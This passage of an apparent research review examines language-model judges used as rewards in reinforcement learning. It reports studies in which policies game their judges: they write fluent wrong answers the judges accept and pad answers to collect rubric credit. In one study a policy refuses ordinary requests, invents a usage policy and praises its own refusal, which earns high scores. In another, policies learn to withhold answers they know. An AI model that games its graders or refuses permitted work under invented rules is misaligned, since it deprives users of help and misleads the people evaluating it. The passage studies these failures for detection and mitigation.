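The rows measure errors against different standards, so they can't be used to rank the graders. The weak judge looks better than GPT-5.1, but it was compared with a panel of stronger models instead of physicians, so any mistake it shared with the panel counts as correct. AceMath-7B-RM was tested on wrong answers made by altering right ones, which may be easier to spot than a policy's own mistakes. The MBPP figure treats a larger set of tests as the truth, but as mentioned earlier, only about half of the apparent false positives are real, so the true FPR is probably near 8%.

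Rule-based checkers have the highest J in the table, but only on mathematics, where answers are short and have a standard form. On general questions, Gupta and Joshi cite AUCs against human labels of 0.61 for a rule-based checker and 0.69 for a model-based one. If both checkers output yes or no, these AUCs correspond to J values of 0.22 and 0.38.

Some judges err by accepting too much, as the judge on MATH-500 did, and others by accepting too little. GPT-5.1 was mostly too strict on medical criteria, and all nine configurations in the Japanese test gave lower scores than the physicians' final labels. The direction of the errors affects how likely a rewarded answer is to be right. If a policy is right 10% of the time, 77% of the answers that AceMath-7B-RM accepts are right, compared with only 22% of those that the MATH-500 judge accepts, although the two graders' J values differ by less than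 0.1.

### Why a fixed test set can mislead

A grader's error rates can change as the policy changes, even if the policy learns no trigger. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured how much these rates depend on the model that wrote the answers. They had 15 models solve 2,347 mathematics problems and problems in two other subjects, then had each model judge the others' solutions without seeing the correct answers. To keep the comparison fair, they used only problems that every model had sometimes got wrong when measuring how often a judge caught wrong solutions.

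As a judge, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those written by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. J cannot be higher than the share of wrong answers that a grader catches, so its upper bound fell from 0.68 to 0.17. Nearly all the judges showed the same pattern in all three subjects. Weak models often contradict themselves or make obvious slips, while strong models tend to make one early mistake and then reason consistently from it, so their wrong solutions look correct.

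Problem difficulty mainly affected how often the judges rejected correct answers. Gupta and Joshi report false negative rates from this study of 49.0% on the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% on the easiest. The judges often solved a problem themselves and compared their answer with the one they were grading, and their own solutions were more often wrong on hard problems. Zhou and colleagues found that the judge had made such a mistake in 39.1% of the false rejections on hard problems.

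A policy that improves during training makes fewer mistakes, but it should also come to resemble the stronger model, so its remaining mistakes should become harder to catch. Suppose accuracy rises from 30% to 80% while the FPR rises from 32% to 83%. The share of all answers that earn an undeserved reward then falls from 22% to 17%, even though the judge can barely tell right answers from wrong ones by the end. However, the comparison is between different models, not between stages of a single policy's training.

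*Beyond Reasoning* (Yang, Zang and colleagues, 2026) did compare a judge with humans before and after training, and found no decline in agreement. The judge was the same Qwen2.5-72B, but here it graded short answers to factual questions and was given the correct answer. On a sample of 200 outputs, it agreed with humans on 89% of those from before training and 95% of those from afterwards, and it never accepted an answer that the humans rejected. With so few outputs the increase could be chance, but a large decline is unlikely. Access to the correct answer probably explains much of why these results differ from those of Zhou and colleagues, because the judge no longer has to find the mistake in a convincing argument. The answers were also much shorter.

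Even a test of the grader on the policy's current answers can miss answers the policy will later learn to write, such as the content-free ones mentioned earlier. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, Qwen2.5-72B accepted single symbols and generic openings such as "Thought process:" 66.8% of the time on average, while GPT-4o accepted them 14.6% of the time.

### Above zero, with exceptions

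Nearly every J in this section is above zero, and most lie between 0.4 and 0.9. The exceptions are on hard questions without a reference answer. The judges that Zhou and colleagues tested did worse than chance on hard natural-language reasoning problems, so their J was negative. Claude Sonnet's within-question AUC of 0.489 on research mathematics, reported earlier, also corresponds to a J just below zero. Since J has to be positive on each question, a high average over a mixed training set would not make up for negative values on some questions.

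A positive J on every question would be enough if the errors were random, but most of them seem to recur. Hisada and colleagues ran their best judge three times on the same answers. Each run disagreed with the physicians' labels on about 15% of the criteria, while any two runs disagreed with each other on only about 7%. When two yes/no verdicts differ, exactly one matches the label, so both runs must have been wrong on 15% − 7%/2, or about 11.5%, of the criteria. Roughly three quarters of the judge's mistakes therefore recurred when it graded the same answer again. Some of these may be mistakes in the labels. The rest must depend on something in the answer or the criterion, and agreement with experts does not show whether a policy could learn to produce it.

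## What happened when models were trained on real judges

Researchers can only find out which of a judge's mistakes a policy will learn to exploit by training the policy on that judge and measuring its true reward with something more reliable. In some of these runs, policies trained on the best judges did almost as well as policies trained on correct rewards. Policies trained on weaker judges often improved briefly and then got worse, while the judges' scores kept rising.

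### More accurate judges usually trained better policies

In *VerifyBench*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested graders that compare an answer with a reference answer. Their test has 1,000 questions, each with one right and one wrong answer, so J is twice the accuracy minus 1. They then used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics problems, with rewards from five of the graders.

| Grader | Accuracy | J | Accuracy on numbers and expressions |
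|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 61.0% | 0.22 | 64.7% |
| Math-Verify (rule-based) | 67.0% | 0.34 | 80.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 81.1% | 0.62 | 82.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.0% | 0.84 | 93.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.8% | 0.90 | 95.8% |

The two most accurate graders produced large gains on three mathematics tests. Yan and colleagues report that the less accurate ones helped less and could make the policy worse. All five graders have a positive J, so random errors at these rates should only have slowed learning.

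The graders differed in more than accuracy, so this result does not establish a threshold between 81% and 92%. They included models from three developers and one rule-based program, and they probably differed in whether they mostly accepted wrong answers or rejected right ones. Math-Verify's overall accuracy also understates how well it grades mathematics, where most answers are numbers or expressions.

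Much of a judge's accuracy can depend on having the reference answer. Without it, Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell from 92.0% to 74.4%, which lowers its J from 0.84 to 0.49.

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner and colleagues replaced the unit tests on MBPP, a coding benchmark, with a language model that read each program and predicted which tests it would pass. The policy, Qwen3 8B, scored 48.7 before training. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, its score peaked at 87.1, compared with 90.0 for real tests, so it achieved 93% of the gain from training on real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, its score peaked at 70.4 after about 40 steps and then fell to 65.2, even though the judge's rewards kept rising.

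Even the gain to 70.4 may have had little to do with the small judge's verdicts, because in the same team's experiments with uninformative verdicts, the best scores were 59.9 on average in one design and 78.1 in another. The small judge correctly marked as passed more than 90% of the tests that programs really passed, so its main weakness was marking failed tests as passed. Each judge had only one run, and Plesner and colleagues measured each judge's errors on the answers of its own policy. A policy that writes more faulty programs lowers its judge's precision even if the judge is no worse, so it is unclear from these figures how much better the larger judge was.

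### Judges that cannot see the right answer

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) paired two small Qwen2.5 policies with eight judges, in 12 combinations. Each judge received an arithmetic problem from GSM8K and a proposed solution, but no reference answer. The reward, between 0 and 1, was based on how strongly the judge favored "Yes" over "No" when asked whether the answer was correct.

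To count acceptances, Wang fixed each judge's threshold before training so that it accepted 80% of right answers. The table shows six of the 12 combinations and a control with correct rewards. Accuracy was measured on 200 new problems using greedy decoding, in which the policy always picks its most likely next token.

| Judge | Policy size (parameters) | Judge's AUC at the start | Wrong answers accepted, start and steps 101–150 | Accuracy, start and step 150 |
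|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.5 billion | 0.759 | 43%, 99% | 33%, 2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.5 billion | 0.740 | 45%, 99% | 33%, 9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5 billion | 0.844 | 27%, 86% | 33%, 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5 billion | 0.885 | 16%, 47% | 33%, 33% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 0.677 | 56%, 98% | 61%, 43% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5 billion | 0.873 | 22%, 54% | 61%, 61% |
| (Correct rewards) | 1.5 billion | | | 61%, 65% |

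No combination raised average accuracy by more than 4 points at any stage. Correct rewards raised the larger policy's accuracy by 5.4 points on a bigger test of 500 problems, so the judges seem responsible for its lack of progress. The smaller policy gained only 2.2 points from correct rewards, which could be chance, so its failure to improve with the judges may have other causes. But its accuracy held steady under correct rewards, so its falls to 2% and 9% must come from the judges.

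At these thresholds, every judge began with a J between 0.24 and 0.64. The theory for random errors predicts improvement in all 12 cases. Instead, the policies learned to write the wrong answers that their judges accepted, and the J of the weakest judges fell almost to zero.

The mistakes that judges accepted were often fluent solutions with no special trigger. In one, the policy correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but added these up to 31 instead of 41. The 7B judge scored this answer 0.82.

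Wang measured the depth of the hacking as the share of initially rejected mistakes that the judge came to accept:

depth = (later FPR − initial FPR) / (1 − initial FPR)

Across the 12 combinations, depth had a rank correlation of −0.69 with the judge's initial AUC, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. Judges with a higher AUC were usually harder to fool, but AUC left much of the variation in depth unexplained. With the smaller policy, depth was 0.37 for Qwen2.5 7B, 0.67 for Llama-3.1 8B and 0.85 for OLMo-2 7B, although their AUCs were all between 0.829 and 0.885. These AUCs also seem to be pooled across questions rather than calculated within each question.

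In two comparisons that Wang chose in advance, the policy that was further below its judge in ability fooled it sooner, in one case 3.5 times as fast. This is evidence against the view that a judge is harder to fool the further its ability exceeds the policy's. But 12 combinations are too few to separate the effect of this gap from that of the judge's own quality.

These runs also show how a short experiment can make a judge look better than it is. After 50 steps with the Qwen2.5 3B judge, the accuracy of randomly sampled answers (pass@1) rose by 13 points for the smaller policy and 23 for the larger, but greedy accuracy barely changed. The policies had become more likely to give the answers that were already most likely, which raises pass@1 without adding any ability.

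### Judges that apply a rubric

On open-ended questions, a judge often checks an answer against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for that question. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the judge marks as met. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions using either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 applied the same rubrics to measure the true reward.

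On medical criteria, the weak judge agreed with the panel 82.9% of the time. Its error rates given earlier, 10.3% and 6.8%, add up to the remaining 17.1%, so they are shares of all criteria. The J of 0.83 calculated from them is therefore too high. If about 30% of criteria were actually met, as in a sample of the untrained policy's answers, J was roughly 0.6 for the weak judge and 0.8 for the strong one.

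Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues measured what share of the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met were rejected by all three panel members. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. With the weak medical judge, the share rose in the same way for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters as for the one with 7 billion.

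The rising share alone does not prove that the policy was increasingly exploiting the judge, because once real progress stops, most new credits will come from borderline criteria, where the judge is most often wrong. But with the weak judge, scores on HealthBench, which has its own rubrics written by physicians, also fell. They peaked at 0.293 at step 200, and by step 450 the policy had lost a quarter of its gain. With the strong judge, scores were still rising at the end of training, when they reached 0.316.

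The two judges made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions, although the weak one made about seven times as many. In 36% of the mistakes, the judge gave credit for a criterion with several parts when the answer met only some of them. In 35%, it credited something the answer only implied or left unsupported, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. A policy can learn to write answers that lead to such mistakes on many questions, for example by briefly mentioning every relevant topic.

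Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to detect the turning point without a panel. They show the policy the rubric, sample answers, and measure how likely the same policy would be to write those answers without the rubric:

gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with it

The gap is normally negative and approaches zero as the policy learns to follow the rubric without being prompted to. In all four main runs, the gap correlated with the panel's reward at 0.91 or higher, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The weak judges' rewards were still at or near their highest when training ended. The gap can be computed without another model, but with one run per setting, it is too early to rely on it for deciding when to stop training.

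### Rubrics that leave out what matters

Even a perfect judge can train a worse policy if the rubric omits something important. In the medical run with the strong judge, the panel preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

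About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, and less than 9% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. Long answers with many claims therefore scored well even if some were false. A stronger judge reduced the problem without removing it. Overall quality fell by 2.26 points with the weak medical judge and by 0.95 with the strong one.

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, propose a reward that also counts what an answer should have left out. They call the usual rubric score recall and add a measure of precision, the share of sentences that are both necessary and factually correct. To judge necessity, each criterion has one point of credit, which the grader splits equally among the sentences that address it. A sentence is necessary if its total credit reaches a threshold, so repeating a point earns nothing extra. The reward is a weighted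 harmonic mean of the two measures, which with equal weights is

2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose one answer covers 80% of the rubric in 20 sentences, of which 8 are necessary and correct, and another covers 70% in 10 sentences, of which 7 are. The usual reward scores the first answer higher, at 0.80 to 0.70, but the new reward scores it lower, at 0.53 to 0.70.

With the usual reward, the trained policy beat the untrained one on only 10.6% of medical test prompts. With the new reward, it won on 68.0%, and its win rate on HealthBench rose from 22.1% to 74.1%. Answers were also up to 2.6 times shorter, with similar rubric coverage. These improvements are large, but GPT-5.4 judged the comparisons and was told to consider qualities that the reward targets. The new reward's advantage over other rubric methods held with other evaluators, but those were also language models.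 The training grader agreed only moderately with stronger models about necessity, so a policy may find new errors to exploit in those judgments.

An incomplete rubric usually does less harm than a misleading one. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which reversing the criteria cut a score from 23.4 to 2.9, while omitting some criteria lowered the score only gradually.

### When the final evaluator is fooled too

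Studies that use a stronger model to measure the true reward can't detect errors that model shares with the weaker one. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) show that this problem can be serious in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They treated gpt-oss-120b's scores as the true scores and trained smaller Qwen3 models to imitate it as judges. Some judges gave a score immediately. Others, trained on the large model's reasoning, reasoned first. Liu and colleagues then trained three policies, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on general instructions.

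After the judges were trained, the reasoning and non-reasoning ones agreed with gpt-oss-120b about equally well, but they had very different effects on the policies. With non-reasoning judges, the training reward rose while the scores gpt-oss-120b gave the policies eventually fell. With reasoning judges, both the judges and gpt-oss-120b gave the policies very high scores. A Llama policy trained with a 4B reasoning judge got much better scores from gpt-oss-120b than one trained with a 14B non-reasoning judge.

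But the Llama policy had learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that the request supposedly broke, and then add an assessment saying that the refusal was appropriate. gpt-oss-120b gave these answers high scores, even though its instructions included a rule meant to stop answers written to manipulate the score. GPT-4.1, the judge for the public benchmark Arena-Hard-V2, also favored them. On that benchmark, the Llama policy beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of creative writing comparisons and ranked above several much stronger models.

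The reasoning judges worked well by gpt-oss-120b's standard only if they had learned from its reasoning. Giving the other judges rubrics written by gpt-oss-120b did not have the same effect. A likely explanation is that the reasoning judges had learned gpt-oss-120b's weaknesses along with its standards, so both overrated the same answers. The experiment therefore shows that reasoning judges can be better substitutes for a particular model, but it does not show that they train policies people would prefer.

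### Which errors spread to new questions

Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, asked which of a judge's errors affect a model's answers to questions outside the training set. In 814 runs, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer short factual questions from memory or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned a reward of 1, a rejected one 0, and "I don't know" 0.5. Each run used 750 training questions and about 750 others for testing. The graders included answer keys, five open judges without reference answers, and the much stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5.

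The fixed reward for abstaining means that J alone no longer determines what the policy should learn. If its answer is right with probability a, answering earns a(1 − FNR) + (1 − a) × FPR on average. That is more than 0.5 when

a > (0.5 − FPR) / J

True reward is 100 for a right answer, 50 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer, so with a perfect grader the policy should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right. The next table applies the formula to Llama and a Qwen3.5-9B judge on PopQA, a large collection of factual questions. Yue and Vance trained and tested mainly on its questions about the best-known subjects. They made the judge stricter by raising the probability of correctness it required. The untrained model scored 80.7 in true reward.

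| Judge's setting | FPR | FNR | J | Answering pays above an accuracy of | True reward | Known capitals of former states refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 49% | 13% | 0.38 | 3% | 81.7 | 0% |
| Accepts as many answers as the answer key | 18% | 26% | 0.56 | 57% | 81.0 | 42% |
| Accepts about half of answers | 6% | 42% | 0.52 | 85% | 74.3 | 88% |
| Accepts about 35% of answers | 2% | 56% | 0.42 | never | 69.0 | 98% |
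| (Answer key) | | | | 50% | 83.7 | 2% |

At the default setting, guessing nearly always earns more reward than refusing, and Llama learned to answer 99% of questions. At the strictest setting, even a policy that was always right would get an average reward of only 0.44 by answering. If the rejections had been random, Llama should have learned to refuse everything. It still answered 39% of questions, because the judge rejected some kinds of answer much more often than others.

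A judge's errors about single answers had little effect on how the policy answered new questions. On training questions, a judge rewarded wrong answers from the policy trained on it 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions, the difference was 3 points. Yue and Vance also built a grader that accepted an arbitrary but fixed 35% of wrong answers. After training, it accepted 83% to 85% of the policy's wrong answers to training questions but only 35% to 36% on new ones, the rate expected by chance. The policy had memorized accepted mistakes rather than learning a general way to get wrong answers accepted.

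Correct verdicts on single answers did not generalize much to new questions either. Yue and Vance compared each trained policy with a simple baseline that sampled 32 answers from the untrained model and abstained where they disagreed most. On average, policies trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points below this baseline, and those trained with Sonnet scored 0.3 above it. Training with a grader that had the answers, or could answer most questions correctly, corrected only about one more answer in a hundred on new questions than training with a grader that did neither.

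### How twelve verdicts removed a category

A judge's errors spread much further when they fall on a recognizable kind of question. The PopQA training set contained 17 questions about the capitals of former states, and Llama answered 12 correctly. At its strictest setting, the Qwen3.5-9B judge rejected 11 of those 12 answers. After training, Llama said "I don't know" when asked about 98% of the 187 other former-state capitals it had known, such as those of the Roman Empire and Yugoslavia, but only 1% of the present-day capitals.

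The judge rated these answers as likely to be correct, but its strictest setting accepted only those with a probability above 98%. For example, it rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic because it gave that answer a probability of 96%.

To confirm the cause, Yue and Vance copied a judge's rejections into a fixed list and changed only the verdicts on the 12 answers. At the setting that matched the answer key's acceptance rate, Llama refused 5% of questions about the unseen capitals when the list accepted all 12 answers and 90% when it rejected them all. At the strictest setting, the refusal rate was 31% when the list rejected none of the 12, 85% when it rejected four, and 97% when it rejected all of them. The 12 questions made up 1.6% of the training set, and each came up about five times during training.

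GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which may help explain why so few verdicts have such a large effect. Suppose seven of eight answers are "Rome" and the eighth is "I don't know". If the judge rejects all seven, the eighth gets an advantage of +2.65. As the policy learns to abstain on other questions, such replies should become more common.

At the strictest setting, Llama also refused to name between 62% and 95% of the former-state capitals that its own judge would have accepted, depending on the judge. The models could still name most of the capitals they refused. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", the policies trained with four different judges gave the right capital for 95% of Llama's refusals and 90% of Qwen's.

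This was not limited to capitals. On new questions asking which country a place is in, Llama policies trained with strict judges refused to answer 83% of those that the untrained model had answered confidently and correctly. Policies trained with equally strict random rejections refused 42%, and those trained with the answer key refused 3%. When a grader rewarded long answers, the policy also gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. The theory of Li and colleagues predicts this pattern because an error grows more easily when many questions share it, and these runs are evidence for the theory in language models.

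Ordinary averages would not reveal the lost category, because the judges changed which answers the policy withheld but hardly changed how many. At the strictest setting, policies trained with judges withheld 25.5 known answers per 100 new questions, compared with 26.6 for policies trained with random rejections and matched on overall abstention rate. In the test of the 12 verdicts at the more lenient setting, overall abstention was 8% when the list accepted the answers and 6% when it rejected them.

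### Five judges and no judge

Combining judges did not prevent the loss. Yue and Vance trained policies on the majority vote of five judges, set to accept 35% of answers. The vote had a higher AUC than any single judge in it, but it still rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 former-state answers. After training, Qwen refused to name 85% of the capitals it had known, and Llama refused to name 95%. The judges often rejected the same correct answers. When one judge rejected a correct PopQA answer, at least two of the three others it was compared with also rejected it in 76% to 88% of cases.

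The strict setting accounts for part of this failure. A looser vote that accepted as many wrong answers as the single judges did at their 50% setting rejected only two of the 12 answers for Qwen and four for Llama. Yue and Vance did not train models with this looser vote. It might have reduced the damage without preventing it, since four rejections by one strict grader were enough to make Llama lose most of the category.

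A grader with no outside knowledge did better. Before training, Yue and Vance sampled 32 answers to each question from the untrained policy. If at least 20 of them matched, the shared answer became the key. Otherwise, only "I don't know" was rewarded. Across both models and three datasets, models trained this way scored on average 0.2 points below those trained with the real answer key (95% interval from 1.1 below to 0.7 above). Qwen refused to answer 9% of the questions about former-state capitals that it had known, and Llama refused 11%.

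The method failed in one of the six cases. On TriviaQA, Qwen scored 3.4 points lower than when it was trained with the answer key. Qwen was so overconfident on these questions that its most common answer was right half the time only when 29 of the 32 samples agreed. Requiring 27 to agree closed the gap, but finding the right threshold takes some labeled questions. Training with Sonnet as the judge still scored 2.0 points higher than training with the policy's own vote, and training with a judge that had the reference answers scored 3.1 points higher.

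Even training on an answer key can badly hurt performance when abstaining can score better than answering. On NQ-open, another set of factual questions, the key accepted only a few wordings and rejected 37% to 39% of right answers. Llama ended below its starting score, and in four of six runs Qwen learned to answer "I don't know" to every question.

These findings come from short answers and from training with a fairly strong KL penalty. Without the penalty, accuracy on new questions fell from about 75% to 39% in two Llama runs with a lenient judge, so the penalty may partly explain why errors about single answers did not spread beyond the training set. Yue and Vance also tried a task about refusing requests, but the judges' rejections did not concentrate on particular categories, so it is still unknown whether whole categories disappear in longer, open-ended answers.

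### Four judges with a J near 0.6

Four of these studies included a judge with a J of about 0.6 before training, and the outcomes were quite different.

| Study | Judge | J at the start | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B with reference answers | 0.62 | Less improvement than with better judges, or a loss |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini with medical rubrics | about 0.6 | A gain, then the loss of a quarter of it |
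| Wang | Qwen2.5 7B, 1.5B policy | 0.58 | No gain, compared with 5.4 points from correct rewards |
| Yue and Vance | Qwen3.5-9B, Llama policy | 0.56 | Average reward almost unchanged, but 42% of one category refused |

J does not predict the outcome across studies, but the designs differ too much to show what does. The judges saw different information. Some studies used an answer key as the standard of truth, and another used a panel of models. Wang's policies were much smaller than the others and were trained without a KL penalty, while Yue and Vance used a strong one. Runs lasted from 120 to more than 450 steps. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which policies took between 68 and 478 steps to exploit biases planted in a judge, so some of the shorter runs may have ended before the worst damage appeared.

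The most useful control is a grader that makes random errors at the same rates as the judge, because it separates the effect of the number of errors from the effect of their pattern. Only Yue and Vance ran something close to this control for their judges. At the setting that matched the answer key's acceptance rate, Llama lost 4% to 5% of the former-state capitals when rejections were random. It lost 38% and 42% with two equally strict judges, but only 3% and 7% with two others.

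## Scoring answers one at a time or comparing them in pairs

The judges in those four studies graded each answer on its own. But GRPO uses only the differences in reward between answers to the same question, so a developer can instead show the judge several answers together and ask which is better. This avoids most ties and removes the need for a stable scoring scale. However, comparisons take more compute and can make a judge more sensitive to features unrelated to quality.

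### How a judgment becomes a reward

The reward can be a yes/no verdict or a rating, say from 0 to 10. With a rubric, the judge can rate each criterion instead of only marking it as met or not.

A judge can also grade a whole group of answers in one call. In *AffectOmni* (2026), a method for training models to interpret emotions, the judge receives all the answers to a question and scores each from 1 to 10 relative to the others. If the judge ranks the group instead, the program can turn the ranks into evenly spaced rewards, from 1 for the best answer to 0 for the worst.

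Judgments on pairs can become rewards in several ways:

- An answer's win share is the fraction of its comparisons that it wins, usually against every other answer in the group.
- With an anchor, the judge compares every answer with the same reference answer. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-Zero*, pick the anchor at random from the group and pay +1 for beating it and −1 otherwise. This is cheap, but it cannot separate two answers that both beat the anchor.
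- The Bradley–Terry model gives each answer a score s and assumes that answer i beats answer j with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(sᵢ − sⱼ))), so a difference of 1.1 means a 75% chance of winning. The program looks for the scores that best fit the results. If the judge has compared every pair once, these scores put the answers in the same order as their win shares, so the model is mainly useful when some comparisons are missing.
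- In a knockout tournament, an answer earns more the further it advances. With a random draw, the two best of eight answers meet in the first round one time in seven, and one of them goes out at once. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ArenaRL*, reduce this risk by first comparing all the answers with an anchor, then using the results to keep strong answers apart in the early rounds.

Many judges favor either the first answer shown or the last, so careful developers run each comparison in both orders. The next table shows the number of calls to the judge for one group of eight answers.

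| Format | Calls | Calls with both orders |
|---|---|---|
| Separate verdicts or ratings | 8 | |
| Ranking the whole group | 1 | 2 |
| Anchor from the group | 7 | 14 |
| Knockout with a random draw | 7 | 14 |
| Knockout after anchor comparisons | 14 | 28 |
| All pairs | 28 | 56 |

The number of calls needed to compare all pairs grows with the square of the group size. For 16 answers, comparing every pair in both orders takes 240 calls, while scoring each answer separately takes 16.

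### Eight answers and a judge that is right 75% of the time

Take eight answers again, two of them right. Suppose the judge prefers the right answer in 75% of the pairs that contain one right and one wrong answer, and chooses at random between two answers of the same kind. Each answer has seven comparisons, so the expected win shares are

right answers: (6 × 0.75 + 1 × 0.5)/7 = 71%

wrong answers: (2 × 0.25 + 5 × 0.5)/7 = 43%

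In a group of G answers with pair accuracy a, the expected gap in average score between right and wrong answers is G(a − ½)/(G − 1), however many of the answers are right. In this example, the gap is 29 percentage points. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the gap in advantage is about 1.3, compared with 2.31 for correct grading. A yes/no grader with false positive and false negative rates of 25% has the same pair accuracy, but its gap in advantage is about 1.1.

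Comparing answers in pairs does better here because seven comparisons partly average out the judge's mistakes. That works only if the mistakes are independent. If one wrong answer is so persuasive that the judge prefers it to both right ones every time, more comparisons repeat the error.

Whether the judge can declare a tie also matters. If ties count as half a win, perfect comparisons give the same advantages as correct grading, +1.73 for right answers and −0.58 for wrong ones. When answers are simply right or wrong, a ranking without ties has to give different rewards to equally good answers. Even if the ranking is perfect, its evenly spaced rewards produce advantages from +1.53 down to −1.53, and the two highest-ranked wrong answers get positive advantages of +0.65 and +0.22.

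### Ties and unstable scales

Yu (2026), in *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, tested how well two judges could order the same 2,046 short descriptions in different formats. Each described what happened in a simulated spacecraft landing game, and the game's own reward supplied the true order. The table shows the share of pairs put in the right order, with ties counted as half.

| Judge | Separate scores, 0 to 10 | Ranking the group | Comparing two | Pairs with equal scores |
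|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 57.1% | 64.3% | 65.2% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 55.3% | 65.7% | 66.0% | 50% |

For the stronger judge, switching from scores to comparisons raises the equivalent J from 0.11 to 0.32. When scoring, the judge gave 731 of the descriptions a 9 and 274 a 0, so half of the pairs were tied, compared with only 2.7% in its rankings. Its scores also put only about 61% of the untied pairs in the right order.

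These descriptions of a game are quite different from the answers a language model writes. The low accuracies are partly due to the instructions, which did not mention that the game withholds its landing bonus while the engines are still firing slightly. Whole-number scores also make ties more likely than necessary. Liu and colleagues avoided this by averaging all the possible scores, weighted by the probability that the judge gave each one. If the judge splits its probability between 8 and 9, the result falls between them. Yu did not test averaged scores.

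Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) found no such advantage for comparison in *J1*. They trained Llama models as judges on the same pairs of answers, some to compare two answers and others to score one at a time. The results on a test with known right answers were as follows.

| Judge | Comparison: right in both orders | Comparison: verdict changed with the order | Scores: right | Scores: tied |
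|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 39.1% | 36.8% | 53.8% | 9.4% |
| 70 billion parameters | 61.2% | 21.9% | 65.0% | 13.7% |

Scoring looks better if only fully consistent verdicts count, but the two formats are nearly equal if a tie or a verdict that changes with the order of the answers counts as half right, as it would for AUC. The smaller judges then get 57.5% for comparison and 58.5% for scoring, and the larger ones get 72.2% and 71.9%. The size of the advantage Yu found may therefore depend on the judge's training, since these scorers had learned from pairs to give the better answer a higher score.

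### True/false verdicts and ratings

A developer who scores answers separately can also reduce ties by asking for ratings instead of verdicts. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang and colleagues trained two small Qwen policies with a weak judge (Qwen2.5-3B) and a stronger one (GPT-OSS-20B). They tested the policies on four sets of medical and scientific questions, which gave 16 comparisons between the formats. Rating each criterion from 0 to 10 produced the better policy in 10 of them. If each format were equally likely to win, ratings would win at least 10 comparisons 23% of the time.

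The case for ratings rests on the stronger judge, which, as mentioned earlier, usually trained better policies with ratings despite being less accurate. The average gain was 1.1 points out of 100. With the weak judge, ratings were more accurate in three of four settings but won only three of eight comparisons. (The two formats need slightly different measures of accuracy.)

Zhang and colleagues attribute the gains partly to fewer ties. With true/false verdicts, 26% to 38% of the pairs within a group had equal rewards, and ratings lowered this share in all eight settings. But all the rewards were equal in only 3% to 8% of groups, so ties had prevented few updates. In one medical setting, asking the stronger judge for a verdict without an explanation raised the share of tied pairs from 35% to 69%, and the share of fully tied groups from 6% to 39%. The resulting policy still scored 26.2% on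 HealthBench, compared with 26.1% when the judge gave explanations. Ties may therefore matter less than the theory suggests, at least in short runs with small policies.

The order of the judge's output made a difference of similar size. Putting the verdict before the critique produced the best or joint best policy in 12 of 16 cases, including all eight with the weak judge, even though it led to more ties than putting the critique first. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a mistaken critique can lead a weak judge to the wrong verdict. That would explain why the verdict-first order did better, but not why, with the weak judge, a verdict followed by a critique also beat a verdict alone by about a point. A critique cannot influence a verdict that has already been written, so the extra point must come from the wording of the prompt or from chance. The gain from ratings is no larger than this extra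 point.

(Asking about all the criteria in one call saved computing, but it produced the better policy in only six of 16 comparisons.)

### What comparisons get wrong

Order bias is the best-known weakness of comparisons, but it is probably not the most serious. Jia and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred the first of two texts about 60% of the time. Yu proves that a bias of this kind leaves the average update unchanged if the order has nothing to do with the answers, although it adds noise. In the landing game, a policy trained on correct comparisons reached a score of 262. When about a quarter of the comparisons were wrong because of order bias, it still reached 250, and when the errors fell mainly on near-ties, it reached 258. Independent flips at the same rate cut the score to 70. (A variant that also learned to predict the comparisons withstood all of these errors.)

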